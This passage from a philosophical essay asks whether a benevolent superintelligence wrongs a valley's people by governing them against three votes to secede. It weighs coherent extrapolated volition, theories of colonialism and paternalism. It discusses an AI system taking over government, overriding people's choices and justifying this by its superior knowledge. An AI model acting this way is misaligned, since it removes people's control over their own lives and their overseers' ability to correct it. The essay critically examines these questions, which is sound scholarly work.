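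Yudkowsky's example suggests the same problem. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and would need years of education before he could design one. Different possible Freds would probably design different systems, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them. Yudkowsky answers that the system should leave people's options open where their future decisions are unpredictable.

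This is a good answer to Sobel, but it limits what the superintelligence may do. If some idealized versions of a pilgrim would give up the pilgrimage and others would risk their lives for it, her idealized values do not settle whether she should go, and the superintelligence has no basis for a ban.

### From knowing better to ruling

David Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. The inference fails even when the knowledge is about people's own tastes. A travel agent who knows exactly which holiday a client would enjoy most still has no right to force him onto the plane.

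Bentham's Bulldog points out that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a vote on which treatments to develop, and that giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve Carlsen's play. These comparisons are less helpful than they look. A patient has no vote on which drugs researchers develop, but she may refuse to take one. Similarly, a beginner should let Carlsen choose his moves if his goal is to win, but not if he wants to play chess himself.

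Raz's account can accommodate the second beginner. In later work, Raz added that an authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Drug safety is probably such a matter, but whether to go on a pilgrimage may not be. On Raz's account, the superintelligence therefore has authority over some parts of life but not others, even if it knows best about all of them.

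Rost adds that Raz's account requires people to be able to judge an authority's track record, though they need not follow its reasoning. Legislators can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target. A superintelligence would be much harder to judge, because its actions might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without them. It could also anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it. In the valley, the obvious test would be whether people were later glad that the superintelligence had overruled them, but the superintelligence also runs the schools, so it influences how the next generation would answer.

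Rost's other concern is John Rawls's requirement that rulers justify their power with reasons citizens can assess. Sometimes people cannot assess the reasons only because someone is hiding them. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending, although its developer kept its workings secret. Disclosure would solve that problem, but it would not help if human minds could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be this hard to follow, because a superintelligence would lose its advantage if it used only reasoning that people could follow.

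A defender can reply that a decision may not wrong people even if they cannot check it. A toddler cannot follow the reasons for his vaccination, but it does not wrong him. On a remedial theory, however, the ruler's legitimacy also matters, and Rawls's requirement applies to that even if every decision is a good one. The defender might do better to accept the requirement and restrict the superintelligence to decisions it can explain. Yudkowsky is partly sympathetic, since he would want a reason he could understand before turning the world over to a volition he could not. But he also guesses that the system would hurt people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophy. If the valley's ruler acted on that guess, its subjects would have no reasons to assess.

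### Two million people among eight billion

Coherent extrapolated volition creates a further problem. It acts on what idealized humans agree about, and the valley has only 0.025% of the world's eight billion people, so nearly all idealized humans could agree on a policy that every idealized member of the valley rejected.

| Agreement among idealized humans | Number who could disagree | Equivalent in valleys |
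|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 billion | 800 |
| 95% | 400 million | 200 |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 4 |
| 99.975% | 2 million | 1 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 0.4 |

Agreement would have to exceed 99.9875% to guarantee that even a majority of the valley agreed. But Yudkowsky suggests that an estimate of roughly 80% agreement might be enough for the system to write its own successor.

The argument that nobody is wronged therefore depends on an ambiguity. It requires each person to authorize what the ruler does to him, but coherent extrapolated volition provides at most the authorization of nearly everyone. The exceptions could all live in one valley, and quite possibly would on matters like language and pilgrimage, since people who grew up together tend to disagree with the rest of the world about the same things.

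The defender can say that strength of feeling counts as well as numbers. Arbital gives the example of animal rights: a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because few other people would gain much from the cruelty. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose a group's influence is its size multiplied by the strength of its wishes. If everyone outside the valley mildly wanted the pilgrimage to stop, the valley's people would have to care about 4,000 times as strongly to balance them. If only 1% of outsiders had that wish, 40 times would be enough. Counting strength of feeling is a reasonable protection for things that hardly affect anyone else, but a weaker one for independence, which outsiders might care about a good deal.

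Yudkowsky also suggests that the system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. This may help the valley less than it seems to, because a ban on a pilgrimage also prevents something. Later in the paper he withdraws the suggestion as a fixed part of the system, because he worries that it would make the original design too hard to improve.

Yudkowsky rejects starting with a superintelligence that consults each person's idealized values separately. He argues that a collective system could later hand control to individuals, but a system built on separate individuals could never revise the rules that divide them. He accepts that starting with a collective system risks what he calls a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority".

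A compromise would be to extrapolate only the valley residents' values. This fits the argument better, although 95% agreement among them would still leave 100,000 people whose idealized selves would disagree. It is also awkward for a superintelligence that is resisting secession, because counting the valley's values separately from everyone else's goes some way towards treating the valley as a political community of its own.

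The defender can still hope that idealization removes the disagreement. Yudkowsky thinks that many disputes rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel each other out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King reinforce each other. But he does not promise agreement, and he says the system must not force it.

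How much agreement there is may also depend on how one looks for it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to find it. They discuss opinion polls and AI tools that summarize what groups think, and conclude that such summaries should guide people without binding them. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and he does not mind as long as the world is a nice place to live. People in the valley would have reason to mind if one definition preserved schooling in their language and another ended it.

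### Idealized people might not want to be overruled

The defender's best reply is that people care about deciding for themselves, and would still care about it under ideal conditions. In a later article, Enoch holds that autonomy makes a life better, other things being equal, and that a life is more autonomous the more control the person has over it. If he is right, idealized people would presumably know this. A superintelligence that served their values would then have to respect their wish to run their own lives, even when they were about to run them badly.

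A person's informed self may want the person to be free to make some mistakes but not others. The man with the antifreeze would be grateful to anyone who stopped him, but a pilgrim's informed self might think the pilgrimage was a mistake and still want the actual pilgrim to be free to make it. Railton's version of idealization allows for this because it asks what the informed self would want for the actual self, which may include the freedom to act against the informed self's judgment.

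Yudkowsky's paper largely supports this reply. It cites *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from all harm but care nothing for their liberty, as an example of what could go wrong. The system he proposes would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wish were that no system should act on their extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would want "emergency first aid" but would not want the system to decide its future. He also expects ordinary voting to take over once people's decisions are close enough to their volitions. Even before then, their actual decisions would count for something, and three votes over ten years are hard to dismiss as a whim.

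The paper does not guarantee any of this. Yudkowsky refuses to write a bill of rights into the system because he thinks programmers who did so would be taking over the world and expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. He guesses that humanity's volition would add a bill of rights itself, but he calls it "a real possibility" that a selfish 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The valley would be protected only if most idealized people wanted to leave communities like it alone.

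There is some reason to think they would, because almost everyone belongs to a small minority on some question, and idealized people would realize that they might be next. If so, a superintelligence that read humanity's values correctly could still knock the antifreeze out of someone's hand. Banning the pilgrimage would be much harder to justify, and replacing an elected government without a vote would be harder still. The superintelligence's claim that the valley residents' idealized selves approve of all four acts would then probably be false, and the principle that serving idealized values wrongs no one would not excuse what it had done.

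## The view that rule without acceptance is itself a grave wrong

Suppose the superintelligence is right about its subjects' idealized values, but it governs a valley whose people have voted three times to leave. Some philosophers think that ruling people who do not accept the rule wrongs them, however well they live under it. Their main evidence comes from colonialism. Colonial governments murdered, tortured, enslaved and robbed their subjects, which is enough to condemn them. But Stilz believes most people would agree that the subjects of a colonial power that committed none of these crimes and governed justly would still have a complaint. If so, rulers owe their subjects something besides governing justly.

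### A well-governed colony

Benevolent colonialism was an actual policy before it became a thought experiment. From the late nineteenth century, reformers such as the British Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society campaigned against lynching and forced labor in the colonies without questioning colonial rule itself. In 1919 the League of Nations created the mandate system to make colonial powers govern in the interest of native populations. A Permanent Mandates Commission, whose staff included many former colonial administrators, required annual reports and investigated and publicized abuses.

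In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly rejected the spirit of this system in its Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples. The declaration affirmed that all peoples have an inalienable right to complete freedom, and that colonial powers must not use a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation as an excuse to delay independence. A colonial power could no longer answer a demand for independence by pointing to its good government. But the declaration only records what governments voted for, and does not explain why a well-run colony should become independent.

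Stilz concludes that colonial independence was justified because something was wrong with the continuing association between a colony and its ruler, however it started. She thinks it is too simple to justify independence as undoing the original conquest. France conquered Normandy and Languedoc in the thirteenth century and the United States conquered the Southwest in 1848, yet neither has to give up that territory. The passage of time doesn't explain the difference, since Britain conquered Ireland and India long before 1848.

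She calls Buchanan's approach instrumentalist. It holds that colonies had a right to independence because their rulers treated them unjustly. This explains a case like the Congo Free State, where King Leopold's officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of rubber, and up to half the inhabitants died. It does not explain what was wrong with a reformed colony that protected basic rights. Buchanan's rule against deposing a legitimate government helps little, because many precolonial governments were probably not legitimate by his criteria.

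Stilz argues that instrumentalists think of people only as "takers" of institutions, who receive protection and services from them. People are also "makers", who want to decide together how to order their common life. A superintelligence could provide excellent protection and services while leaving people nothing to decide together. Stilz admits that a committed instrumentalist can deny that benevolent colonialism is wrong, so she directs her argument at people who wouldn't deny it.

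### Giving everyone a vote

On what Stilz calls the democratic view, colonial rule was wrong because the colonized had no say in the laws they lived under. In a popular version of this view, refusing people a vote marks them as inferior. The democratic view covers cases that the instrumentalist misses. In the 1890s, an independent India might not have protected human rights any better than Britain did, but on the democratic view Britain still had no right to rule Indians, because they had no national legislature to elect.

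Stilz tests the view on a hypothetical case she calls Political Incorporation. Instead of supporting the Libyan revolution of 2011, France overthrows Qaddafi, annexes the country and governs it justly. Libyans get the same rights as other French citizens, including the vote. Nobody has second-class status, so Libyans have no complaint on the democratic view. She still thinks the annexation is wrong, because Libyans may prefer to keep their own political community.

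Stilz adds a referendum across France and Libya, in case the annexation is objectionable only because nobody voted on it. The annexation wins almost entirely on French votes, since on her population figures the French outnumber the Libyans by about eleven to one. Everyone has had an equal say, but the annexation still looks objectionable because the Libyans never had a separate say. Only a group can have a separate say, and an individual's right to vote does not settle which people he should vote with.

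Ireland and Algeria are close to real examples. Ireland elected members of the British House of Commons from 1801 until 1922, and France gave all adult Algerians the vote in the 1950s, yet popular opinion at the time saw Irish and Algerian independence as just causes. The valley's people are worse off than the Libyans because they have lost their elected government, and elections across the whole order would only put them in the Libyans' position.

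### People as makers

Stilz's own view, which she calls associative, starts from the idea that a state keeps going because its people obey its laws, pay its taxes and cooperate with its officials. In a well-functioning state, most of them do so willingly. They are doing something together, although most of them never meet. She takes from Hegel the idea that to be free, people need institutions that protect their rights, and they also need to experience upholding those institutions as their own activity, rather than as something an alien power makes them do.

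A state must therefore meet two conditions to have a claim to rule a population. The first is minimal justice, which requires the state to protect basic rights, including security, subsistence and the ability to form and express political opinions. The second is affirmation, which requires that citizens by and large value their political cooperation, and that they do so for reasons other than fear or indoctrination. A state can meet these conditions without full democracy, provided people are free to dissent. Affirmation also need not be unanimous. An anarchist who rejects every state has no claim to self-determination, partly because he has a duty to support some just state and partly because scattered individuals cannot run a state.

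Unlike defenders of idealized consent, Stilz requires that subjects actually affirm the rule they live under. Proof that they would affirm a superintelligence's rule if they were wiser would not satisfy this second condition. The valley's ruler may satisfy minimal justice, but most of its subjects want to leave.

She cares about affirmation partly because rulers whom people do not accept have to force them to cooperate, which usually brings repression and unrest. This practical reason is weak in the case of a superintelligence, which might keep order without hurting anyone. She also cares about it because people who willingly uphold their institutions can see them as their own creation, and value them for more than the services they provide. If Argentina annexed Brazil overnight and Argentina's laws were just as good, a tourist in Brazil would have no reason to mind, since she just needs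 some system of law there, but a Brazilian who values what he and his fellow citizens have built would mind a great deal.

Stilz also gives a smaller example from university hiring, where she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to choose. If the dean overruled the department and appointed the candidate she preferred, she would still consider herself disrespected. Similarly, a superintelligence might wrong the valley's people by imposing policies that most of them already favored.

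Not everyone cares about politics in this way. Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a government to his relationship with a life insurance company. Stilz concedes that the objections to benign foreign rule would be much weaker if most people felt as he did, but she expects that most would protest strongly. The valley's votes are some evidence that its people don't share Einstein's attitude, though voting to leave one political order does not prove that they would value the next.

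Colonial governments needed local people to pay taxes, obey officials and often serve as officials, but a superintelligence might need nothing from anybody. Its subjects would then play no part in upholding their institutions, willingly or unwillingly. It seems more natural to say that the superintelligence had completely frustrated their interest as makers, though someone might conclude that they had no such interest to frustrate.

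### Who is the author?

Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, compares benign colonial rule to slavery under a benevolent master. A kind master is better than a cruel one, but slavery is wrong however kind the master is, and Renzo thinks the same of colonial rule.

He explains this by treating a political community as an agent whose decisions come from the way its members interact, for instance by voting and cooperating with officials. To be self-determining, the community must be able to decide and act at all, which a person in a coma cannot do. Its members must also make those decisions themselves. A man under hypnosis still acts, but he carries out someone else's decisions. Colonized peoples were like the hypnotized man because they kept their communities functioning, but under laws that came wholly or partly from the colonizers.

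On this view, foreign rule without acceptance is a grave wrong even when foreigners hold only part of the control. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities under traditional leaders and said he wanted the indigenous people to take part in their own government. This hope proved unrealistic, but Renzo argues that colonial rule would have wronged Tanganyikans even if the plan had worked, since British officials would still have shared control over the community's decisions. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could not remove the valley's complaint by giving the valley an advisory council.

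Loss of authorship is a problem for anyone who defends the superintelligence by appealing to idealized values. If a hypnotist makes a man do exactly what he would have chosen after long reflection, the hypnotist serves the man's idealized values, but the man is still not the author of his actions. A defender could answer that the superintelligence works from a model of its subjects' own minds, so its decisions come from them. But Renzo cares about people exercising their agency, and predicting what they would decide is different from their deciding it. The defender's answer is even weaker under coherent extrapolated volition, because the minds modeled would mostly be those of outsiders.

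Renzo defines the colonial wrong as control by another political community that has legal authority over the colony, and he distinguishes it from the wrong that a local tyrant commits. This distinction fits a superintelligence badly, because a superintelligence that nobody controls is neither another political community nor a local tyrant. The poor fit affects what to call the wrong more than how bad it is, since Renzo regards both colonial rule and local tyranny as serious wrongs.

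### The better husband and the kind master

Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), focuses more on how a political association begins. Drawing on Kant, she argues that peoples who come into contact have a duty to associate on equal and reciprocal terms. A people that refuses a fair offer may be acting wrongly, but nobody is entitled to force it to accept, because an offer backed by force is a threat. For example, if Susan and Lina ought to negotiate terms and Lina refuses to talk, Susan may not assault her to make her talk.

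Ypi's view goes further than doubts about hypothetical consent. On this view, imposing the superintelligence's rule would wrong the valley's people even if they would accept it under ideal conditions and morally ought to accept it now.

Ypi compares imposing a better association on people to forced marriage. A woman's parents have married her to a man who drinks and bullies her. They come to regret it, so they end the marriage and force her to marry someone richer and more sophisticated. The new husband is better, but she again has no say in whom she marries. Ypi leaves open whether imposing a better association might sometimes be justified, all things considered, but she thinks it would still wrong the people who had to join.

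Republican philosophers hold that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not anyone uses it. They call this freedom non-domination. Valentini's *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015) cites the republican philosopher Philip Pettit for the example of a master who always guesses what his slave intends to do and allows it. Many people would still object, because the slave depends on the master's will. Republicans would therefore also object to a ruler that could override people at any time, even if it always followed their present wishes.

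The valley's people have no way to hold the superintelligence to its design, just as a slave has no way to hold a kind master to his temperament. The superintelligence's defenders might say that its design checks its power by tying it to people's idealized values, but the master's temperament restrains him too.

However, non-domination gives weaker support for secession than it may seem, because independence might not end the domination. If the neighboring superintelligence could retake an independent valley whenever it chose, it would still dominate the people there, even if it no longer interfered with them. They would need some limit on its power, which a new border does not provide by itself.

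### Does benevolent colonialism wrong anyone?

Valentini denies that colonialism has a distinctive procedural wrong, meaning one that lies in how colonizers made decisions rather than in what they did to people. She imagines that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada, governs it reasonably justly and gives Canadians an equal vote. It is hard to find a plausible principle that this violates. If a ruler needs each person's consent, almost every government commits this wrong, since hardly any Swedes, for example, have consented to their own government. Requiring only each person's endorsement would still make Sweden's rule at home colonial if a few Swedish anarchists withheld theirs.

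If the will of Canada as a collective is what counts, then the will of a tyrannical state should count as well, even when its subjects would welcome a takeover. Valentini rejects this conclusion because she thinks groups matter only for what they do for the legitimate interests of individuals.

Renzo answers that she has posed a false choice between wronging individuals and wronging a collective, because a community's interest in governing itself is its members' interest in deciding together. A takeover therefore wrongs both. Han van Wietmarschen also rejects the choice in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018). Stilz avoids the problem of the anarchists because she asks for affirmation by a wide majority, not by everyone.

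Valentini considers two conclusions. The harsher is that a takeover wrongs nobody if it leaves people as justly governed as before. On this view, the feeling that it does wrong them is mistaken, and arises because real takeovers tend to be violent and predatory and people's intuitions have adapted to real cases. The milder is that taking over a reasonably just community can be wrong, either because it frustrates people's interests as makers or because ignoring the community's accepted procedures disrespects its members, as jumping a queue does in Britain. But she says that many colonized societies were probably not reasonably just, and neither were their colonizers, so real colonialism would seldom have involved this wrong.

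Valentini's milder conclusion supports the valley's case more than that of former colonies. The valley had an elected government, and if it was reasonably just, replacing it could be the kind of wrong she allows for. Her harsher conclusion threatens the valley's case, because it suggests that the whole case against benevolent colonialism comes from an unreliable intuition.

There is some reason to trust the intuition. The dean and the parents who choose a better husband have no armies, and people have plenty of experience with well-meaning bosses and relatives, whose interference they often object to even when it turns out well. Still, a university might forgive a lot of high-handedness from a dean who could cure cancer.

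Cosmopolitans, who hold that individuals matter equally whatever political community they belong to, have a further reason for doubt, and a few of them accept that benevolent colonialism would not be wrong in itself. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, lists Stilz, Renzo and Ypi as thinking colonialism wrong in itself. He lists his own work and Valentini's on the other side, along with Margaret Moore's view that colonialism is only "contingently unjust". None of the doubters excuses historical colonialism. Someone who agreed with them could judge the superintelligence by how each person fares under it. That position is consistent, but anyone who takes it should probably also accept the French annexation of Libya.

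### When the ruler really does know better

Colonial rulers also claimed superior judgment, but their claim was false and served their own interests, whereas the superintelligence's claim is true by hypothesis. Ypi traces the colonial claim back to 1539, when the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria reported the argument that American Indians were close to mad, so Spanish princes might govern them for their own good. Vitoria accepted the premise only for the sake of argument. Three centuries later, John Stuart Mill wrote without such reservations that foreign conquest was likely to benefit nations he considered barbarous.

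Buchanan's recent work on colonialism relies heavily on this difference. Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, argue that the fundamental wrong was regarding the colonized as incapable of managing their own affairs, like minors or mentally incompetent adults. They accept that taking away a people's self-determination was a serious wrong, but they think the denial of personal autonomy is more basic. This objection may seem not to apply if the superintelligence's subjects really are much less capable than it is.

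It does not lapse so easily, because being less capable than someone else is different from being incapable. An ordinary adult who lives next door to a genius is still a competent adult. The valley's people had a working elected government, so a ruler who thought them unable to manage their own affairs would be mistaken, however intelligent it was. The superintelligence could avoid this mistake by recognizing that they were competent, though less capable than itself. But if it claimed a right to overrule them for that reason alone, it would commit Estlund's expert/boss fallacy.

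Weltman objects that Agrawal and Buchanan have not found the fundamental wrong, because terrible colonialism can occur without the attitude they describe. King James I's charter for Virginia called the native inhabitants savages, but it also let the colonists issue coins to make trade with them easier, which suggests he expected the native inhabitants to be rational traders. Japan colonized Korea largely to protect itself and expand its role abroad. Weltman adds that benign colonialism would presumably lack the wrong Agrawal and Buchanan identify, so they do not explain why it would still be objectionable.

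The account in *So What's Wrong with Colonialism* also depends on what the ruler knows. It traces colonialism's distinctive injustice to epistemic injustice (roughly, a wrong done to people as knowers) and to the denial of colonized peoples' traditions. A superintelligence that understood the valley's traditions better than anyone alive would be harder to accuse of this, though it could still refuse to take its subjects' judgment seriously.

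By contrast, Stilz, Renzo, Ypi and the republicans assume from the start that the colonial power governs well or that the master is kind, so their arguments don't depend on the ruler being wrong. Similarly, the dean takes the decision away from the department even when he or she picks the right candidate.

Whether the ruler really knows better still matters, because the good that a wrong does can sometimes justify it. A superintelligence that does know better can do far more good than a colonial governor who only believed that he did. Ypi suggests that making an association more just might offset the wrong of imposing it. Superior judgment could therefore justify ruling people without their acceptance, even if that rule still wronged them.

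Stilz also departs from the 1960 declaration by allowing some delay before independence. If a people cannot yet sustain minimally just institutions, foreign rule can be provisionally legitimate while they develop the ability. But her test is only whether they could govern with minimal justice, not whether someone else would govern better. The valley would therefore not have to wait just because a superintelligence had better judgment.

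### From a wrong to a right to leave

Even if rule without acceptance wrongs people, it may not entitle them to secede. Stilz concludes that people who persistently cannot affirm their state have a pro tanto claim to redraw political boundaries. Others must weigh this claim against the risks of civil unrest, ethnic conflict and human rights violations. Independence might satisfy the claim, but so might federalism or more internal autonomy. She denies that her argument gives anyone a unilateral right to claim territory by force.

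The strength of the claim depends partly on why people are alienated. Stilz compares many colonized peoples to a woman whose husband, a former alcoholic, is now sober, loving and sorry, but who may reasonably be unable to value the marriage after what happened. Scotland and Quebec have no comparable history of oppression, and their separatists want, at least in part, to pursue different political priorities. Stilz thinks such groups also have a claim, but a weaker one, so it may be fair to make them bear heavier burdens for leaving or first seek an arrangement short of independence. If alienation is a group's only complaint, its claim can justify imposing at least moderate burdens on others, but not always very heavy ones.

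For the stronger claim, a group needs four things:

- a past history of coercion, conflict or oppression by a state that is now minimally just
- a long period in which it has been unable to affirm its membership in that state
- representative political practices of its own
- the capacity to build minimally just institutions

The valley plausibly has the last three. Its people used to elect their own government, and three votes in ten years are the kind of evidence Stilz asks for, at least if turnout was high. Whether the valley has the relevant history depends on how one judges the removal of that government.

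Ypi separates the wrong from secession more sharply, arguing that not every colonial wrong gives its victims a claim to secede, because the remedy for unequal terms is to make them equal. Guadeloupe and Martinique are still part of France, but their residents are full citizens with representatives in both houses of the French parliament, and she sees no continuing injustice there. On her view, the superintelligence might remedy the wrong by renegotiating its relationship with the valley on equal terms. But it is hard to see how two million people could negotiate as equals with something so much more powerful and intelligent.

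Stilz offers some support for counting rule without acceptance as a grievance, though a remedial theorist could accept the preceding points and still deny that it is one. She describes claims to redraw boundaries as remedial because they arise only when a state's legitimacy fails, and she counts persistent alienation as one such failure. She also thinks that a state facing persistent majorities for independence is morally obliged to negotiate arrangements that the group can more readily affirm, including independence in severe cases. If the superintelligence has refused to negotiate, the valley can complain of a broken obligation as well as an unwanted ruler, and that complaint is close to the ground for secession that Buchanan considered adding in 2021.

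## When overriding people's wishes violates basic rights

A strict remedial theorist could agree that ruling the valley's people without their acceptance wrongs them, and still ask which of their basic rights it violates. Stilz quotes Buchanan as reserving secession as a remedy for people whose government persists in injustices such as "genocide or massive violations of the most basic individual human rights". Stopping one person from doing one foolish thing falls far short of that standard. Overriding people's wishes could meet it only if doing so interfered with a basic right, affected a great many people and continued for a long time.

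A paternalistic ruler may also deny that it overrides anyone's will, on the grounds that the choices it blocks were never really voluntary.

### Choices that are not really voluntary

John Stuart Mill held that the only good reason to use power over an adult against his will is to prevent harm to others, yet he allowed a passer-by to stop a man from crossing a damaged bridge. Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher who did most to develop Mill's position, thought the two were consistent because the man does not want to fall into the river, so holding him back does not oppose his will. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Feinberg's conclusion, known as soft paternalism, that a state may prevent conduct that harms only the person himself when that conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or step in temporarily to find out whether it is.

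In 1971 Feinberg described a doctor who refuses to prescribe a drug because it will harm the patient. One patient insists that the drug is harmless, while a second accepts that it is harmful but thinks the pleasure is worth it. The first patient resembles the man at the bridge, since he is wrong about a fact and does not mean to hurt himself. Refusing the second would be hard paternalism, because his choice is voluntary.

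A superintelligence could make nearly every disagreement look like the one with the mistaken patient. Suppose a woman in the valley wants to marry, keep bees and move to the coast. The superintelligence knows how the marriage will probably go, that she will develop an allergy to bee stings, and which houses will flood. Even a pilgrim who says she accepts the risk does not know which stone will give way. Some fact would almost always change a person's mind, so the superintelligence can call almost any override soft paternalism without lying.

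Conly finds the line unstable even among humans. She points out that Feinberg counts many acts as involuntary that people do willingly but without thinking clearly. Motorcyclists who ride without helmets know it is dangerous, but they may not vividly imagine life after a serious injury. They "sort of know" the facts, and she thinks people live most of their lives that way. She concludes that there is no natural division between informed and uninformed choices, and that only the harms and benefits of interfering can settle whether to interfere. If she is right, the line does not protect the valley, because a superintelligence would presumably weigh those harms and benefits better than anyone.

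### A threshold that does not rise with the ruler

The trouble comes from comparing what a person knows with what the ruler knows, instead of with what the decision requires. A patient who consents to surgery should know its purpose, its main risks and the alternatives, but she does not need to know everything the surgeon knows. Her consent does not become less valid when a better surgeon joins the hospital.

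Feinberg held that everyone above a minimum level of competence is equally entitled to run his or her own life, even though some people judge much better than others. He did require a choice to be more fully voluntary when the possible harm was graver and harder to reverse, as with jumping off a cliff, but this requirement does not become stricter because the observer is more intelligent.

Conly could object that any particular threshold for an informed choice is arbitrary. The exact legal limit for alcohol in drivers' blood is also somewhat arbitrary, but it is still useful. An ordinary careful adult would have to be able to meet the threshold, because a test that no human can pass does not separate informed choices from uninformed ones. The ruler also must not change the threshold whenever it wants to override somebody.

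With a fixed threshold, superior knowledge is a reason to inform people before it is a reason to interfere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feinberg held that one may provide information or point out a flaw in someone's reasoning, but must then respect their voluntary choice. A superintelligence could explain most risks better than any doctor, and it could warn people when a danger was beyond human understanding. A warning from a ruler with an excellent record is good information even without the reasons. Patients accept a doctor's word in the same way when they cannot follow a drug's chemistry. Someone who hears the warning and goes ahead is unlike the man at the bridge, who does not know about the danger.

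The threshold also limits how long a soft paternalist may interfere. Finding out whether a man knows that a bridge is damaged takes a few minutes, so the need to find out cannot justify a ten-year ban.

AI developers already face a small version of this problem. *Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggests that AI systems should sometimes resist a user's short-term preferences when these conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. For example, an assistant might push back if a user who has said he wants to finish a novel asks it to plan another holiday. The paper calls this consented guidance if the user has authorized it, and technocratic imposition if someone else defines or enforces the goals. It also says that people should be able to choose a system that simply follows instructions.

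That covers stated goals, but the paper leaves open the question of what a system should do when its own assessment of someone's flourishing contradicts that person's preferences. The valley's ruler acts on wishes that nobody has stated, so under the paper's distinction it imposes goals on people, even if it has identified their idealized values correctly.

### When the ruler really does judge better

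People can know enough to make a voluntary choice and still choose badly. If the superintelligence knows that they are doing so, whether overriding them still wrongs them depends on what makes paternalism wrong.

Feinberg compares a person to a sovereign state. Just as a well-run country may not annex a badly run neighbor to improve its roads, nobody may take over a competent adult's life to improve it. On this view, people have authority over their bodies, their privacy and the main decisions of their lives, and this authority takes priority over their own good when the two conflict. It doesn't depend on people being the best judges of their own good, so it would be no weaker if a superintelligence judged better.

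On Feinberg's account, a superintelligence's benevolence does not lessen the wrong of overriding people's wishes, but the account does not help much in identifying which wrongs could justify secession. Feinberg thinks sovereignty is all or nothing, so a trivial interference violates it as surely as a serious one. Helmet laws and forced surgery would both violate it, so something else has to explain why only forced surgery might justify secession.

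Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that paternalists do wrong by substituting their own judgment or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they think their own is better. This can disrespect the person's ability to judge, their entitlement to decide, or both. A superintelligence's superior judgment weakens the complaint about ability, since it is hardly insulting to be considered worse than a superintelligence at predicting landslides, but it doesn't weaken the complaint about entitlement.

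A defender might say that the superintelligence is not substituting its own judgment for a person's. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes external paternalists, who impose standards from outside, such as society's values, from internal paternalists, who replace a person's current judgments with those she would make herself under suitable conditions. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify. But the superintelligence still acts in her place, like the hypnotist who makes a man do what he would have chosen anyway.

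Jonathan Quong's 2011 account is more vulnerable. He thinks paternalism is presumptively wrong because it treats adults as unable to pursue their own good effectively, which diminishes their status as free and equal citizens. Critics ask how it can be wrong to act on a well-founded belief about what someone is able to do. They add that equal status never meant equal skill at making decisions, and that everyone makes mistakes. A superintelligence can also argue that it doesn't rank any citizen below another, because by its standards all humans are poor judges.

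This reply works better for general rules than for personal ones. A law that makes everyone wear a helmet insults nobody in particular. A superintelligence could instead decide case by case, and let one sister climb a mountain but stop the other because it predicts that she would panic. This would restrict fewer people, but the sister it stopped and her neighbors would know that the ruler considered her less fit to run her own life. Quong's complaint then regains some force, even if the prediction is correct.

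An argument about AI and democracy suggests that, on any of these accounts, overriding people's wishes might not be wrong if it were based on certainty. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask who should settle the norms that AI systems follow. Because reasonable people disagree about norms, nobody can simply show that the ones imposed are correct, and democratic procedures are meant to supply the missing justification. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if people were certain what they ought to do, they could legitimize coercion by showing that its demands were well founded. A superintelligence with that certainty might therefore seem able to justify coercion without a democratic vote.

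But this looks like Estlund's expert/boss fallacy again, since proving that a pilgrim ought to stay at home would not entitle others to keep her there. Also, only the superintelligence would be certain, and its subjects would have to take its word for it.

### From helmets to children

Whether a wrong is grave enough to justify secession depends on what the ruler does and to how many people. The points above don't make it grave enough on their own. The five acts below, starting with the mildest, relate to Buchanan's list of basic rights in different ways.

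| Act | Right on Buchanan's list | Whom a general policy reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Making riders wear helmets | Usually none | Every rider, permanently |
| Compulsory medical treatment | Security of the person | Patients who refuse treatment, as long as the policy lasts |
| Banning the pilgrimage | Freedom from religious persecution | Most of the valley, every year |
| Controlling what people may read | Freedom of expression | Every reader, continuously |
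| Removing children | None that names the family | Parents and children, often for life |

A helmet law easily meets the conditions of scale and persistence, but it is not a grievance because it usually violates no basic right on a large scale. It can violate religious freedom if it applies to Sikhs who wear turbans. Britain exempted them from its motorcycle helmet law in 1976, and a superintelligence could avoid the problem just as easily.

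Compulsory treatment is harder to assess because the patient's history matters. Ben-Moshe describes a Mr. R., who was paralyzed from the neck down when his horse threw him. A few days later, with his mental capacities intact, he asked his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. If the doctors wait because they think the trauma has cut him off from his long-held values, their decision is easier to defend than forcing a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness because society considers the religion mistaken.

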